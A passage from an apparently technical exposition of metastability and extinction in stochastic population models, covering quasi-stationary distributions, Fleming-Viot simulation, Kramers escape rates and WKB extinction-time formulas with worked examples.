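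The Ricker model fails the test because its birth rate per head falls exponentially with density while its death rate per head stays constant, so a population that starts ten times larger always needs some extra time to come down. Barbour and Pollett (2011), in *Total variation approximation for quasi-equilibrium distributions, II*, ask whether the model's infinitely many quasi-stationary distributions make its long-term behaviour ambiguous. They modify the process so that it restarts immediately after each extinction, at a size drawn from a return distribution. This returned process never ends and has an ordinary stationary distribution. For large Ricker populations, the stationary distribution hardly depends on the return distribution, unless the return distribution includes extraordinarily large sizes. The original process also stays close to this stationary distribution for a very long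 time, so the ambiguity has little practical importance.

In a tiny population the return distribution does matter. With two hosts and R0 = 2, restarting with one infected host gives probabilities (0.667, 0.333) of having one and two infected hosts, while restarting with two gives (0.5, 0.5). The true quasi-stationary distribution lies between them.

### Computing the distribution

For a finite chain of moderate size, standard software can find the eigenvectors of L directly. Méléard and Villemonais did this for their population, which was capped at 100.

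Dickman and Vidigal use a simpler iteration for birth-death processes. For the SIS model, with μ_1 = 1, the eigenvector equation gives each probability from the two before it:

μ_{n+1}·α_{n+1} = (λ_n + μ_n − α_1)·α_n − λ_{n−1}·α_{n−1}.

One guesses α_1, calculates the other entries, and adds them all up. If the sum is S instead of 1, one divides the guess for α_1 by S and repeats. In the two-host case, starting from α_1 = 1, the successive guesses are 1, 0.667, 0.600, 0.588 and 0.586. Dickman and Vidigal checked their results by integrating the full master equation until the mean size of the surviving population stopped changing, and got identical distributions.

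When the number of states is too large for such methods, simulation remains. Simply discarding extinct runs is wasteful, since with θ = 0.5 only about 1 run in 22,000 survives for 20 lifetimes. A Fleming-Viot particle system, which Burdzy, Hołyst, Ingerman and March introduced in 1996 for this purpose, avoids the loss:

1. Start M copies of the process, called particles, in non-absorbed states.
2. Let them move independently according to the ordinary rates.
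3. When a particle reaches the absorbing state, move it at once to the current state of one of the other M − 1 particles, with equal probability for each.
4. Continue until the proportions of particles in the different states settle, and use these proportions as the estimate of α.

States where particles tend to survive gain the particles that other states lose. The number of relocations per particle per unit of time estimates θ.

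The particles are not quite independent, because they copy one another's positions. *Quasi-stationary distributions and Fleming-Viot processes in finite spaces* (Asselah, Ferrari and Groisman, 2009) showed that the correlation between two particles is of order 1/M, and that the long-run proportions converge to the unique quasi-stationary distribution of a finite chain as M grows. In the two-host model, the exact long-run average share of particles with one infected host is 0.600 with two particles and 0.588 with ten, compared with the true value of 0.586.

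Error in the estimate can come from running the simulation too briefly for the particles to settle or from using too few particles. *Central Limit Theorem for stationary Fleming–Viot particle systems in finite spaces* (2018) separates these two sources. *Quantitative results for the Fleming-Viot Particle system and quasi-stationary distributions* (2013) gives an explicit rate at which the particles settle. Where infinitely many quasi-stationary distributions exist, the method can still select one. *Convergence of the Fleming-Viot process toward the minimal quasi-stationary distribution* (2018) concerns convergence to the one with the shortest mean time to absorption, which in the branching process with R0 below 1 is the Yaglom limit.

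### The Gaussian approximation

For a large population with a positive attracting fixed point, the quasi-stationary distribution is close to a bell curve around that point. Its width depends on the balance between noise and the pull back to the fixed point. In the logistic model with R0 = 2 and N = 100, about 100 births and deaths occur per lifetime near n = 50. Each changes the population by one, so together they add about 100 to the variance per lifetime. The deterministic pull shrinks deviations at rate R0 − 1 = 1, so it reduces the variance at a rate of twice its current value per lifetime. These effects balance at a variance of 50, giving a standard deviation of about 7. For general R0 above 1, the same calculation gives a variance of N/R0.

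Chazottes and colleagues proved a bound on the error of this kind of approximation for models whose birth and death rates per head depend on n/K, where K sets the scale of the population as N does here. If x* is the attracting fixed point, the total variation distance between the quasi-stationary distribution and a Gaussian with mean x*·K and a variance proportional to K is at most a constant times 1/√K. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of sizes. In their logistic example, the birth rate per head is a constant b, the death rate per head is d + n/K, and the Gaussian has mean (b − d)·K and variance b·K. Raising b and d by the same amount increases the variance without changing the mean, so two populations with the same fixed point can fluctuate by very different amounts.

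Their assumptions don't cover the SIS model, in which crowding lowers the birth rate. Schreiber and colleagues recount that Nåsell had already used less rigorous methods to approximate that model's quasi-stationary distribution by a normal distribution for R0 above 1 and a geometric one for R0 below 1. For their own discrete-time version, Schreiber and colleagues proved that, as N grows, the infected share under the quasi-stationary distribution concentrates at the positive fixed point if R0 is above 1 and at zero otherwise.

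Near R0 = 1, the bell curve is a poor fit unless N is very large. With N = 100 and R0 = 2, the fixed point lies seven standard deviations above zero. With R0 = 1.2, it lies at about 17, less than two standard deviations above zero, so the bell curve would give noticeable probability to negative population sizes. At R0 = 1, the deterministic equation has no positive fixed point, and demographic noise alone sustains the surviving infections. Dickman and Vidigal found that these infections have a mean size of about 0.685·√N, or about 69 infected hosts out of 10,000.

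## Metastable states and what sets them apart

A metastable state needs more than a quasi-stationary distribution. It is a region where the process settles quickly and then stays for far longer than it took to settle. The relaxation time is the time the process needs to settle, and the escape time τ is the mean time until it leaves.

With R0 = 2 and N = 100, deviations from n = 50 fade within about one lifetime, while extinction takes 128 million lifetimes on average. No particular ratio of the second time to the first marks the border of metastability, so mathematicians let N grow and require the ratio to go to infinity. Chazottes and colleagues proved that it does for a class of models with a single attracting population level. In these models, the extinction rate falls roughly as √N·e^(−cN) for some positive constant c, while the gap between the first two eigenvalues shrinks no faster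 than 1/log N. A large population therefore needs a time of order N log N at most to come close to its quasi-stationary distribution, and then stays close to it for an exponentially long time.

*Metastability and low lying spectra in reversible Markov chains* (Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues) defines metastability with probabilities instead of times. Each metastable region has one representative state. From any state, the chain must have a reasonable chance of reaching a representative before it returns to its starting state. From a representative, the chance of reaching another representative before returning must be far smaller.

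### The signature in the eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of the matrix of transition rates also show the two time scales. If the matrix includes the absorbing states, a distribution that never changes has eigenvalue 0. Schlichting and Slowik (2017), in *Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev constants for metastable Markov chains via capacitary inequalities*, start from a chain that cannot cross between its regions. Each region then has its own stationary distribution, so the eigenvalue 0 occurs once per region. If rare crossings in both directions connect the regions, only one eigenvalue remains 0. The other zeros typically become tiny non-zero eigenvalues, separated from the rest by a gap.

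A chain of four states shows this. States 1 and 2 form one region, states 3 and 4 form another, and the chain jumps back and forth within each region at rate 1. It can move between regions only by jumping between states 2 and 3, at rate 0.001 where the table lists the jump as allowed.

| Possible crossings | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, −2, −2 |
| From 2 to 3 only | 0, −0.0005, −2, −2.0005 |
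| Both ways | 0, −0.001, −2, −2.001 |

Without crossings, both regions are absorbing sets. If the chain can cross only from state 2 to state 3, the second region is still absorbing, so its exit rate stays zero, but the first becomes metastable. While in the first region, the chain spends about half its time in state 2, so it leaves at a rate of 0.0005, or after 2,000 time units on average. If the chain can cross both ways, both regions are metastable.

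The remaining zero in the last row corresponds to a stationary distribution that gives each of the four states a probability of one quarter, not to an absorbing state. Any finite chain has at least one such zero, so one also has to check which states have positive probability under the stationary distribution. In the one-way chain, only states 3 and 4 do.

Bovier and colleagues proved that each tiny eigenvalue is close to the inverse of the mean exit time from one metastable state, if these times differ enough. The two-way chain doesn't meet this condition because its regions are equally hard to leave. Its tiny eigenvalue is minus the sum of the two escape rates.

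The coexistence game from the section on absorbing states has both kinds of eigenvalue. With N = 100, it has two zero eigenvalues, one for "all A" and one for "all B", and one of about −1/17,000,000 per generation for the mixture of both types.

### Loss of memory

If a process settles into a metastable state much faster than it escapes, how it entered that state has little effect on when it escapes. In the logistic population with R0 = 2 and N = 100, each time the population leaves n = 50, it has about a 1 in 700 million chance of reaching zero before returning to 50. These excursions are independent and have the same small chance of ending in extinction, so the time to extinction is close to exponential. It is exactly exponential when the population starts from the quasi-stationary distribution.

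Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, sketches the same argument for a particle in a valley, pushed around by random kicks. He divides time into intervals long enough for the particle to return near the bottom and counts how many pass before it escapes. Day proved in 1983 that, in the limit of weak noise, the escape time divided by its mean has an exponential distribution.

*Asymptotically exponential hitting times and metastability* (2014) assumes only that the mean time to reach the target is much longer than the mean time to return to either a reference state or the target. The argument therefore requires neither a valley nor a reversible process, meaning one that looks statistically the same when run backwards.

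### Populations that settle but do not stay

Extinction with R0 below 1 and neutral drift both have quasi-stationary distributions, but neither has separate time scales for settling and absorption. "Settling" is the time surviving populations take to approach the quasi-stationary distribution, and "absorption" is the mean time from there to extinction or fixation. The following values are for N = 100.

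| Model | Settling | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, R0 = 2 | about 1 lifetime | 128 million lifetimes |
| Logistic, R0 = 0.5 | about 2 lifetimes | about 2 lifetimes |
| Moran, coexistence game | about 3 generations | 17 million generations |
| Moran, neutral | 25 generations | 50 generations |

With R0 = 0.5, nothing keeps the surviving populations from dying out. Dickman and Vidigal call quasi-stationary properties below the threshold a finite-size effect, because the share of occupied sites goes to zero as N grows. As N increases, the lifetime stays near 1/(1 − R0) for R0 below 1, grows as √N at R0 = 1, and grows exponentially for R0 above 1. The relaxation time at R0 = 1 also grows as √N, so a large N doesn't produce a metastable state there either.

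Neutral drift can last a long time in absolute terms. Dickman and Vidigal studied the neutral voter model, in which two individuals with different opinions end up sharing either one with equal probability. Among runs in which both opinions survive, every mix eventually becomes equally likely. The same is true of the two types in the neutral Moran model, where absorption from that point takes N/2 generations on average in a population of size N. In a population of a million, the two types therefore coexist for about 500,000 generations, only twice the roughly 250,000 that the mix needs to settle. The population wanders over all possible mixes, with no preferred mix to return to.

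A process with no pull towards a preferred state can still be metastable if the exit is hard to find. *Metastable Markov chains* (2017) gives the example of a random walk on high-dimensional cubes that share only a small part of their boundaries. The walker has time to spread over one cube before it reaches a point where it can enter the other. The neutral Moran model has no such bottleneck, because its states form a line with an exit at each end.

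### Long transients near a vanished fixed point

A system can also linger where it has no fixed point. *Transient phenomena in ecology* (Hastings et al., 2018) describes several kinds of long transient, including slow passage near the "ghost" of an attractor that has disappeared.

Suppose a fish stock grows at a rate of 1 per year when it is sparse, and a fleet removes a constant amount h per year. If x is the stock as a share of its unfished level, then

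dx/dt = x(1 − x) − h.

With h = 0.24, the stock has an attracting fixed point at x = 0.6 and a repelling one at x = 0.4. As h rises to 0.25, the two points converge at x = 0.5, and for any larger h there is no fixed point. The stock then falls to zero, but very slowly near x = 0.5, where the rate of change is only 0.25 − h. With h = 0.2501, a stock that starts at its unfished level takes about 310 years to collapse and spends 294 of them between 0.6 and 0.4. With h = 0.26, it collapses in about 27 years.

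The first stock changes so slowly that a biologist who watched it for fifty years might think it had settled. However, its exit time is predictable, whereas the escape time from a metastable state is random. If the stock has already spent 250 years between 0.6 and 0.4, it has about 44 years left there, while the expected remaining life of a metastable population does not shrink with age. A larger stock follows the deterministic path more closely and still collapses after about 310 years. With h = 0.24, by contrast, the stock around 0.6 would be metastable, because only a rare run of chance losses could take it below 0.4, and the mean time until that happens grows exponentially with N.

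### The order of limits

The difference between a metastable state and a permanent one disappears in an infinite population. Suppose a logistic population with R0 = 2 starts from its quasi-stationary distribution. The probability that it is still alive after t lifetimes is

S(N, t) = e^(−t/τ(N)),

where the escape time τ(N) grows exponentially with N. If N goes to infinity first, S is 1 at every fixed t, and it remains 1 when t then goes to infinity. If t goes to infinity first, S is 0 for every fixed N, and it remains 0 when N then goes to infinity. The state lasts for ever in the first case and never survives in the second.

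In the eigenvalues, the first order of limits turns the tiny non-zero value into an exact zero.

Real populations and real horizons are both finite, so the outcome depends on the ratio of the horizon to τ:

| N | Mean time to extinction, in lifetimes | Alive after 1,000 lifetimes | Alive after 1 billion lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 68 | fewer than 1 in a million | practically none |
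| 100 | 128 million | 99.999% | 0.04% |
| 200 | about 2·10¹⁶ | all but 1 in 20 trillion | all but 1 in 20 million |

The probability of survival approaches 1 down each column, where N grows and the horizon stays fixed. It falls towards 0 along each row, where the horizon grows and N stays fixed, although for N = 200 it has hardly fallen after a billion lifetimes. If the horizon grows in proportion to τ, the probability approaches neither 0 nor 1. After τ lifetimes, 37 percent of populations survive, whatever their size.

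### What happens after the escape

Some metastable states end in absorption, and others lead to a state that the process will also leave. The deterministic equation may not show which kind a state is. In a population with a strong Allee effect, deaths outpace births below a critical density, for instance because individuals fail to find mates. The equation for this population has two attracting points, zero and a positive level, with a repelling threshold between them. The equation for a particle that rolls into one of two valleys has the same arrangement. Random kicks can take the particle out of either valley, but the population can never leave zero.

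Hou, Yan and Zhou (2026), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and sharp metastable asymptotics for birth–death processes*, analyze the Allee case for large populations. Some time after the start, the population is either extinct or distributed around the positive level according to its quasi-stationary distribution. The probability of the second outcome is the probability of reaching the positive level before zero. This probability is close to one half for a population that starts at the threshold, and it rises from near 0 to near 1 as the starting size increases across a band around the threshold whose width is proportional to √N. After N³ time units, this split has appeared, but few of the established populations have died out. For an established population to die out later, a rare fluctuation must first carry it below the threshold, where it tends to shrink to zero.

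Without an absorbing state, the particle keeps moving between the two valleys. If it stays in one for 1,000 time units on average and in the other for a million, it spends 99.9 percent of its time in the second valley in the long run. Both valleys are metastable, judged by how long the particle stays in them, but physicists often use the word only for the shallower valley and call the deeper one stable. In a population that ends in extinction, the long-run share of time spent in the metastable state is zero.

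A metastable state can appear as an absorbing state in a simplified model. Landim and Seo (2016), in *Metastability of non-reversible random walks in a potential field*, studied a random walk among several valleys of different depths. The time to escape a valley grows exponentially with its depth times N, a scaling parameter. With N = 100, a valley of depth 0.3 therefore holds the walker roughly e²⁰, or 500 million, times as long as one of depth 0.1. Suppose we record only which valley the walker is in and measure time in units of the shallow valleys' escape time. As N grows, the walker's path then approaches a simple chain of jumps between valleys. The deeper valleys are absorbing states in that chain, although the walker eventually leaves them in the full model.

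### The Ehrenfest urn

A very long waiting time does not always come from a metastable state, as an early model in statistical physics shows. In 1872, Boltzmann argued that collisions between the molecules of a gas steadily lower a quantity he later called H until the gas reaches equilibrium, which would explain why entropy rises. Zermelo objected in 1896, citing Poincaré's theorem that a mechanical system with fixed energy in a closed container repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to almost any starting state. A gas that has spread from one half of a container to the whole must therefore eventually gather in that half again, which raises H. Boltzmann accepted the theorem but replied that the return would take far too long for anyone to observe.

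Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised a model in 1907 that shows how a system can both approach equilibrium and return to its start. It has N balls in two urns, A and B. At each step, one ball, chosen at random, moves to the other urn. If urn A holds n balls, it loses one with probability n/N and gains one with probability 1 − n/N.

With N = 100 and all the balls in urn A at the start, the gap between the average number of balls in urn A and 50 shrinks by 2 percent per step, so the average is 50.9 after 200 steps. In the long run, each ball is equally likely to be in either urn, independently of the others, so urn A is full in a fraction 1/2¹⁰⁰ of all steps. The mean time between steps at which it is full is therefore 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3·10³⁰ steps. At a billion steps per second, that is about 40 trillion years, or about 3,000 times the age of the universe. The mean time between exactly even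 splits is only 12.6 steps.

The nearly even split is the equilibrium, although it looks metastable on time scales alone because the balls reach it within a few hundred steps and need 10³⁰ to fill one particular urn. If the steps occur at random times at rate 1, the eigenvalues are 0, −0.02, −0.04 and so on down to −2. None is tiny without being zero, and the zero belongs to the stationary distribution, which is concentrated around n = 50. A full urn is a rare fluctuation away from this equilibrium. When urn A is full, the next step must remove a ball, and there is then a probability of about 99 percent that the balls reach an even split before urn A fills again. The full urn therefore cannot be a representative state in the definition by Bovier and colleagues.

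*Conditioned, quasi-stationary, restricted measures and escape from metastable states* (2014) makes the same distinction. A truly metastable process moves to the stable phase after it escapes. The urn model has no other phase, so the process returns to the one it left.

If, however, an experimenter ends the game as soon as urn A is full, the balls move as before until then, but the full urn becomes an absorbing state with eigenvalue 0. The nearly even split now has an eigenvalue of about −8·10⁻³¹ and is metastable, because the balls can no longer return to it after they fill the urn.

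## Escape rates: Kramers' formula and its counterpart for populations

The escape time from a metastable state typically grows exponentially with the barrier divided by the noise strength. Chemists and physicists first found this for a particle that random kicks push over an energy barrier. The calculation for populations has the same structure, except that the system size N replaces the inverse noise strength and the barrier has to be calculated from the birth and death rates.

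### A particle in a double well

A particle moves in a landscape of height U(x), where a hill separates two valleys. Friction is so strong that the particle's velocity is proportional to the slope. In a short interval Δt, it moves downhill by U'(x)·Δt and receives a random kick with mean zero and variance 2ε·Δt, where ε is the noise strength. The particle starts in the valley whose bottom is at m. The top of the hill is at s, and the barrier is ΔU = U(s) − U(m).

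In the long run, the probability density of the particle's position is proportional to e^(−U(x)/ε), so it is e^(ΔU/ε) times as high at m as at s. The mean time until the particle reaches the other valley contains the same factor:

τ ≈ C·e^(ΔU/ε).

This is the Arrhenius law. Van 't Hoff proposed it for chemical reactions and Arrhenius later gave it a physical justification, as Berglund recounts. Strictly, the law is that ε·ln τ approaches ΔU as ε goes to zero, which does not determine C, so C could be 3 or 3,000.

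Eyring and Kramers, in papers of 1935 and 1940, supplied C. For a particle on a line, the Eyring-Kramers formula is

τ ≈ 2π/√(U''(m)·|U''(s)|) · e^(ΔU/ε).

The second derivatives measure how sharply the landscape curves at the bottom of the valley and at the top of the hill. Smaller curvatures mean longer escape times, because a flatter valley gives the particle more room away from the hill, and the particle lingers longer on a flatter hilltop. A particle that reaches the top falls back into the valley about half the time, so the mean time to reach the top is about half of τ.

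On a line, the formula follows from an exact expression for the mean time:

(1/ε)·∫∫ e^([U(z) − U(y)]/ε) dy dz,

where z runs from the start to the target and y runs over all positions on the starting side of z. For small ε, almost the whole integral comes from z near the hilltop and y near the valley bottom. Replacing U by a parabola at each of these points turns the double integral into a product of two bell-curve integrals, √(2πε/|U''(s)|) and √(2πε/U''(m)). Multiplying them by e^(ΔU/ε) and dividing by ε gives the formula.

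Take U = x⁴/4 − x²/2. The valleys are at −1 and 1, with a height of −0.25, and the hilltop is at 0, with a height of 0, so ΔU is 0.25. The second derivative, 3x² − 1, equals 2 in the valleys and −1 on the hilltop, so the factor in front is 2π/√2 and

τ ≈ 4.44·e^(0.25/ε).

With ε = 0.05, the exponent is 5 and τ is about 660; with ε = 0.01, the exponent is 25 and τ is about 3.2·10¹¹. Making the noise five times weaker lengthens the escape time by a factor of almost 500 million, while the relaxation time within a valley stays near 1/U''(m), or 0.5. The next term of the approximation multiplies τ by about 1 + 1.5ε, so the formula is several percent too low at ε = 0.05 and 1.5 percent at ε = 0.01. The escape time is finite for every positive ε, so neither valley is absorbing.

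In more than one dimension, the particle normally crosses at the lowest pass between the valleys, and a broad pass shortens the escape time because there are more ways through it. Berglund notes that this version of the formula was not fully proved until 2004.

The formula also has a counterpart for forces that do not come from any landscape. Freidlin and Wentzell assigned every path an action, which grows with the squared difference between the path's velocity and the velocity given by the deterministic equation. The least action needed to reach a point, called the quasipotential, replaces the height. In a landscape, the least-action path up is the path down in reverse, and its action is exactly ΔU. Without a landscape, the paths up and down can differ. For that case, Bouchet and Reygner (2015), in *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes*,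 derived a formula with the quasipotential in the exponent and an additional factor that builds up along the escape path.

A particle with inertia posed a different difficulty, because the kicks change its momentum directly but its position only indirectly. In *Eyring-Kramers law for the underdamped Langevin process*, Lee, Ramil and Seo (2025) proved the formula for such a particle in a landscape with two valleys. They describe proving it as a long-standing open problem.

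### From the master equation to a barrier

A population model does not start with a landscape, so physicists calculate one with the WKB method, which Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin developed for quantum mechanics. Assaf and Meerson apply it to the quasi-stationary distribution α.

The starting point is the master equation for α. In a metastable state, the rate at which probability leaks into extinction, 1/τ, is so small that it can be left out, and the equation becomes

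0 = λ_{n−1}·α_{n−1} + μ_{n+1}·α_{n+1} − (λ_n + μ_n)·α_n.

Now let x = n/N, and write λ(x) and μ(x) for the birth and death rates divided by N. The method looks for a solution of the form

α_n ≈ e^(−N·S(x)),

where S is an unknown function that will play the role of the height. If n falls by one, x falls by 1/N and N·S(x) falls by about S'(x). Writing p for S'(x), this means that α_{n−1} is about e^p times α_n, and α_{n+1} is about e^(−p) times α_n. The rates themselves hardly change over a single step when N is large. Dividing the equation by N·α_n therefore leaves

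H(x, p) = λ(x)·(e^p − 1) + μ(x)·(e^(−p) − 1) = 0.

In mechanics, a function of position and momentum like H is called a Hamiltonian. It determines the motion through dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x. This turns a difficult equation for N probabilities into a problem about the paths of an imaginary particle with position x, momentum p and energy zero.

Apart from x = 0, the condition H = 0 has two solutions. The first is p = 0, for which dx/dt = λ(x) − μ(x). This is the deterministic equation. The second is

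p = ln(μ(x)/λ(x)), for which dx/dt = μ(x) − λ(x).

This is the deterministic equation run backwards. It takes the population from the attracting fixed point x* down to zero, and it is the most probable path to extinction. The barrier is the difference in S between the two ends of this path:

S(0) − S(x*) = ∫ ln(λ(x)/μ(x)) dx, from x = 0 to x = x*.

At a given x, the odds that the next step is up rather than down are λ to μ. The integral adds up the logarithms of these odds along the whole path, so it measures the total bias against the population's decline.

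### What a fatal decline looks like

Along the most probable path to extinction, births occur at the rate λ·e^p, which equals μ, and deaths at the rate μ·e^(−p), which equals λ, so the two rates are swapped. In the logistic population with R0 = 2 and N = 100, twenty individuals normally have 32 births and 20 deaths per lifetime. In a population that happens to be on its way to extinction, they typically have 20 births and 32 deaths, and this reversal is due only to chance.

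Such a run is also short compared with the more than 100 million lifetimes the population spends near 50 beforehand. According to the deterministic equation, this population takes about ten lifetimes to grow from one individual to 49.9, so the most probable decline over the same range also takes about ten lifetimes.

If several individuals can die in one event, H contains a term for each size of jump. Assaf and Meerson show that H = 0 still has exactly one solution besides p = 0 at each x, except at the fixed points, where the two coincide. That solution no longer has to be the deterministic path in reverse. For several interacting populations, a closed formula is rarely available even for the barrier. Assaf and Meerson (2016), in *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations*, describe how to compute the path and its barrier numerically. The exponential growth of τ with N also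 assumes a well-mixed population without environmental noise.

### Extinction times in the SIS model

In the SIS model, λ(x)/μ(x) is R0·(1 − x), and the fixed point is x* = 1 − 1/R0. The barrier is therefore

∫ ln[R0·(1 − x)] dx = x*·ln R0 − (1 − x*)·ln(1 − x*) − x* = ln R0 + 1/R0 − 1.

The last step uses 1 − x* = 1/R0. With R0 = 2, the barrier is ln 2 − 0.5, or 0.1931.

The factor in front of the exponential requires more care because the approximation fails when only a few infected hosts are left and a single step is no longer small compared with n. Assaf and Meerson treat small and large n separately and then match the results.

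For small n, crowding hardly matters, so the birth rate is close to R0·n and the death rate is n. Solving the equation for α step by step from n = 1 gives

α_n ≈ (R0^n − 1)/[(R0 − 1)·n·τ],

where 1/τ appears because it equals α_1. Once R0^n is large, the −1 in the numerator no longer counts.

For large n, the distribution near the fixed point is a bell curve with variance N/R0, so its peak has the height √(R0/(2πN)). Going down from there to a small n multiplies the probability by e^(−N·barrier)·R0^n. The next order in 1/N contributes a further factor of 1/√(λ(x)·μ(x)), which grows from 1/x* at the fixed point to N/(√R0·n) at small n. Altogether,

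α_n ≈ x*·√(N/(2π))·(R0^n/n)·e^(−N·barrier).

Both expressions are valid if n is much larger than 1 but much smaller than √N. Setting them equal there gives the mean time to extinction:

τ ≈ √(2π/N) · R0/(R0 − 1)² · e^(N·(ln R0 + 1/R0 − 1)).

Assaf and Meerson obtain this formula with time in units of the mean infection duration, and point out that it agrees with results that others had found by different methods. The exact recursion for birth-death processes offers another check. With R0 = 2, the formula and the recursion, started from n = N/2, give these values in mean lifetimes:

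| N | Exponent | Formula | Exact recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.9 | 53 | 68 |
| 50 | 9.7 | 1.1·10⁴ | 1.2·10⁴ |
| 100 | 19.3 | 1.23·10⁸ | 1.28·10⁸ |
| 200 | 38.6 | 2.12·10¹⁶ | 2.16·10¹⁶ |

The formula is 22 percent too low at N = 20 and about 2 percent too low at N = 200. Adding about twelve hosts makes the infection last ten times as long.

The same integral gives the growth rate of the fixation time quoted in the section on absorbing states. In the coexistence game with payoffs of 1 and 2, λ/μ is (2 − x)/(1 + x), and integrating its logarithm from 0 to one half gives ln(32/27), or about 0.17. Antal and Scheuring found the same rate by another method. In this game the population can fix at either end, and the two barriers are equally high.

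### Populations that share a deterministic equation

The deterministic equation does not determine the barrier. Assaf and Meerson's examples include a population in which crowding raises the death rate and one in which crowded individuals annihilate each other in pairs. With suitable scaling, both follow the same deterministic equation as the SIS model, dx/dt = R0·x(1 − x) − x, yet their extinction times differ. For R0 = 2 and N = 100, their formulas give:

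| Effect of crowding | Variance added per lifetime at n = 50 | Barrier | Mean time to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer births | 100 | 0.193 | 120 million lifetimes |
| More deaths | 200 | 0.153 | 1.6 million lifetimes |
| Deaths in pairs | 250 | 0.137 | 510,000 lifetimes |

All three populations fluctuate around 50 individuals and return to that level equally fast on average. Fluctuations are larger and extinction comes sooner when more events occur per lifetime or when a single event removes two individuals. Someone who measured only the average growth curve could therefore misjudge the extinction time by a factor of more than 200.

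If crowding kills through encounters between two individuals, the number of possible pairs is proportional to n(n − 1) rather than n², because no individual competes with itself. Using n(n − 1) instead of n² multiplies the mean time to extinction by R0, even though it doesn't change the barrier or the deterministic equation for large populations.

Chazottes and colleagues proved the result for the case in which crowding adds an n² term to the death rate. They obtained the same barrier and the same factor in front, with a relative error of order (ln N)³/√N.

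### How the barrier shrinks near R0 = 1

As R0 approaches 1, the fixed point moves towards zero and the force that pulls the population back weakens as well. The barrier is the area under a curve whose width and height both shrink in proportion to R0 − 1, so it falls roughly as (R0 − 1)²/2. For N = 1,000, the formula gives:

| R0 | Barrier | (R0 − 1)²/2 | Mean time to extinction, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
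| 2 | 0.193 | 0.500 | about 10⁸³ |
| 1.5 | 0.0721 | 0.125 | about 10³¹ |
| 1.2 | 0.0157 | 0.020 | 15 million |
| 1.1 | 0.0044 | 0.005 | about 700 |

A thousand hosts are thus enough to sustain an infection with R0 = 1.5 beyond any conceivable time horizon, but not an infection with R0 = 1.1. With R0 = 1.1, about 4,400 hosts would be needed to give the same exponent as a hundred hosts with R0 = 2.

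The formula requires N·(R0 − 1)² to be much larger than 1. In the last row this quantity is only 10, so the 700 lifetimes are a rough estimate. With N = 100, the formula gives 36 lifetimes for R0 = 1.2 and 43 for R0 = 1.1. This can't be right, because a less infectious disease does not last longer. For these values, as at R0 = 1, the state is not metastable.

### Why the diffusion approximation fails

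A common shortcut replaces the jumps of the population by continuous random motion with the same mean and variance. The probabilities then obey a Fokker-Planck equation, for which the methods for a particle in a landscape are available. Over a short interval Δt, the share x changes by (λ − μ)·Δt on average, with a variance of (λ + μ)·Δt/N. In this approximation, the barrier becomes

∫ 2(λ − μ)/(λ + μ) dx instead of ∫ ln(λ/μ) dx.

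The two expressions agree closely where births and deaths nearly balance. With z = (λ − μ)/(λ + μ), the exact logarithm is 2(z + z³/3 + z⁵/5 + …), and the diffusion approximation keeps only the first term. Near the fixed point z is small, so the approximation gives the right bell curve, including its variance. Far from the fixed point, the error from the omitted terms accumulates.

For the SIS model with R0 = 2, the diffusion approximation gives a barrier of 1 + 2·ln(2/3), or 0.1891, compared with the correct 0.1931. The error is only 2 percent, but N multiplies the barrier in the exponent, so the estimated extinction time is too short by a factor of 1.5 at N = 100, about 60 at N = 1,000, and 5·10¹⁷ at N = 10,000. In their 2016 review, Assaf and Meerson cite many studies that found the same kind of error, usually exponentially large in N. They add that even the WKB exponent without the factor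 in front is usually more accurate than the diffusion approximation.

The shortcut works near R0 = 1, where births and deaths almost balance all the way down to zero. With R0 = 1.2 and N = 1,000, the difference in the exponents changes the extinction time by only about 2 percent. In *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, Doering, Sargsyan and Sander (2005) derived exact and large-N extinction times below, at and above the threshold. They compared these with simulations of the SIS model and concluded that the Fokker-Planck approximation is valid only quite near the threshold.

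Large N justifies the approximation only for typical fluctuations, which are sums of many small steps and therefore nearly Gaussian. A decline to extinction is far from typical, because it requires births to occur at the usual death rate and deaths at the usual birth rate.

### Extinction from above a threshold

Assaf and Meerson distinguish two scenarios of extinction. In the SIS model with R0 above 1, zero repels in the deterministic equation, so chance has to carry the population all the way down. In a population with a strong Allee effect, deaths outpace births below a threshold x_1, so zero attracts. Chance then only has to carry the population from its upper level x_2 down to x_1, and the ordinary excess of deaths over births does the rest. The barrier is the integral of ln(λ/μ) from x_1 to x_2, and the mean time to extinction is

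τ ≈ 2π/[λ(x_2)·√(|S''(x_1)|·S''(x_2))] · e^(N·barrier).

This closely resembles the Eyring-Kramers formula, with the threshold as the hilltop and the upper level as the valley. The factor in front of the exponential does not depend on N, whereas in the SIS model it falls as 1/√N. As the population approaches the point at which it can no longer persist, the barrier shrinks as δ³, where δ is half the distance between x_1 and x_2. In the SIS model, it shrinks as the square of the endemic level's distance from zero.

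The formula is the same whether the population dies out after crossing the threshold, settles at another positive level, or grows without limit. Assaf and Meerson explain that the escape time depends on the flow of probability past the threshold, not on where the population ends up. The value of τ therefore doesn't show whether the population has entered an absorbing state, which it can't leave, or another metastable state, from which it can later return.

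In September 2026, Hou and colleagues proved the formula for a class of birth-death processes with a strong Allee effect. Their theorem bounds the relative error by a constant times (ln N)³/√N. It assumes, among other conditions, that the birth and death rates per head both increase with density and cross exactly twice. The proof constructs approximate solutions of the eigenvalue equation on either side of the upper level and joins them at that level. The leading eigenvalue gives the extinction rate, and its eigenvector shows how the outcome depends on the starting size.

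One of the models that their theorem covers has the deterministic equation

dx/dt = x(x − a)(1 − x),

with the threshold at a and the upper level at 1. Let the birth rate per head be (1 + a)·x + 1 − a and the death rate per head x² + 1, so that an individual in a sparse population lives for one unit of time on average. With a = 0.2, the barrier is 0.060 and the factor in front is 5.7. With a = 0.5, they are 0.013 and 9.9. For N = 500, the mean time to extinction is then about 6·10¹³ lifetimes with the lower threshold and about 7,000 with the higher one, although both populations fluctuate around 500 individuals.

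As the section on metastable states described, the distribution of a population that starts near the threshold soon comes close to a mixture of extinction and the quasi-stationary distribution. Hou and colleagues also give the weights of the two. If the population starts z·√N individuals above the threshold, the probability that it reaches the upper level before dying out approaches

Φ(z·√|S''(x_1)|),

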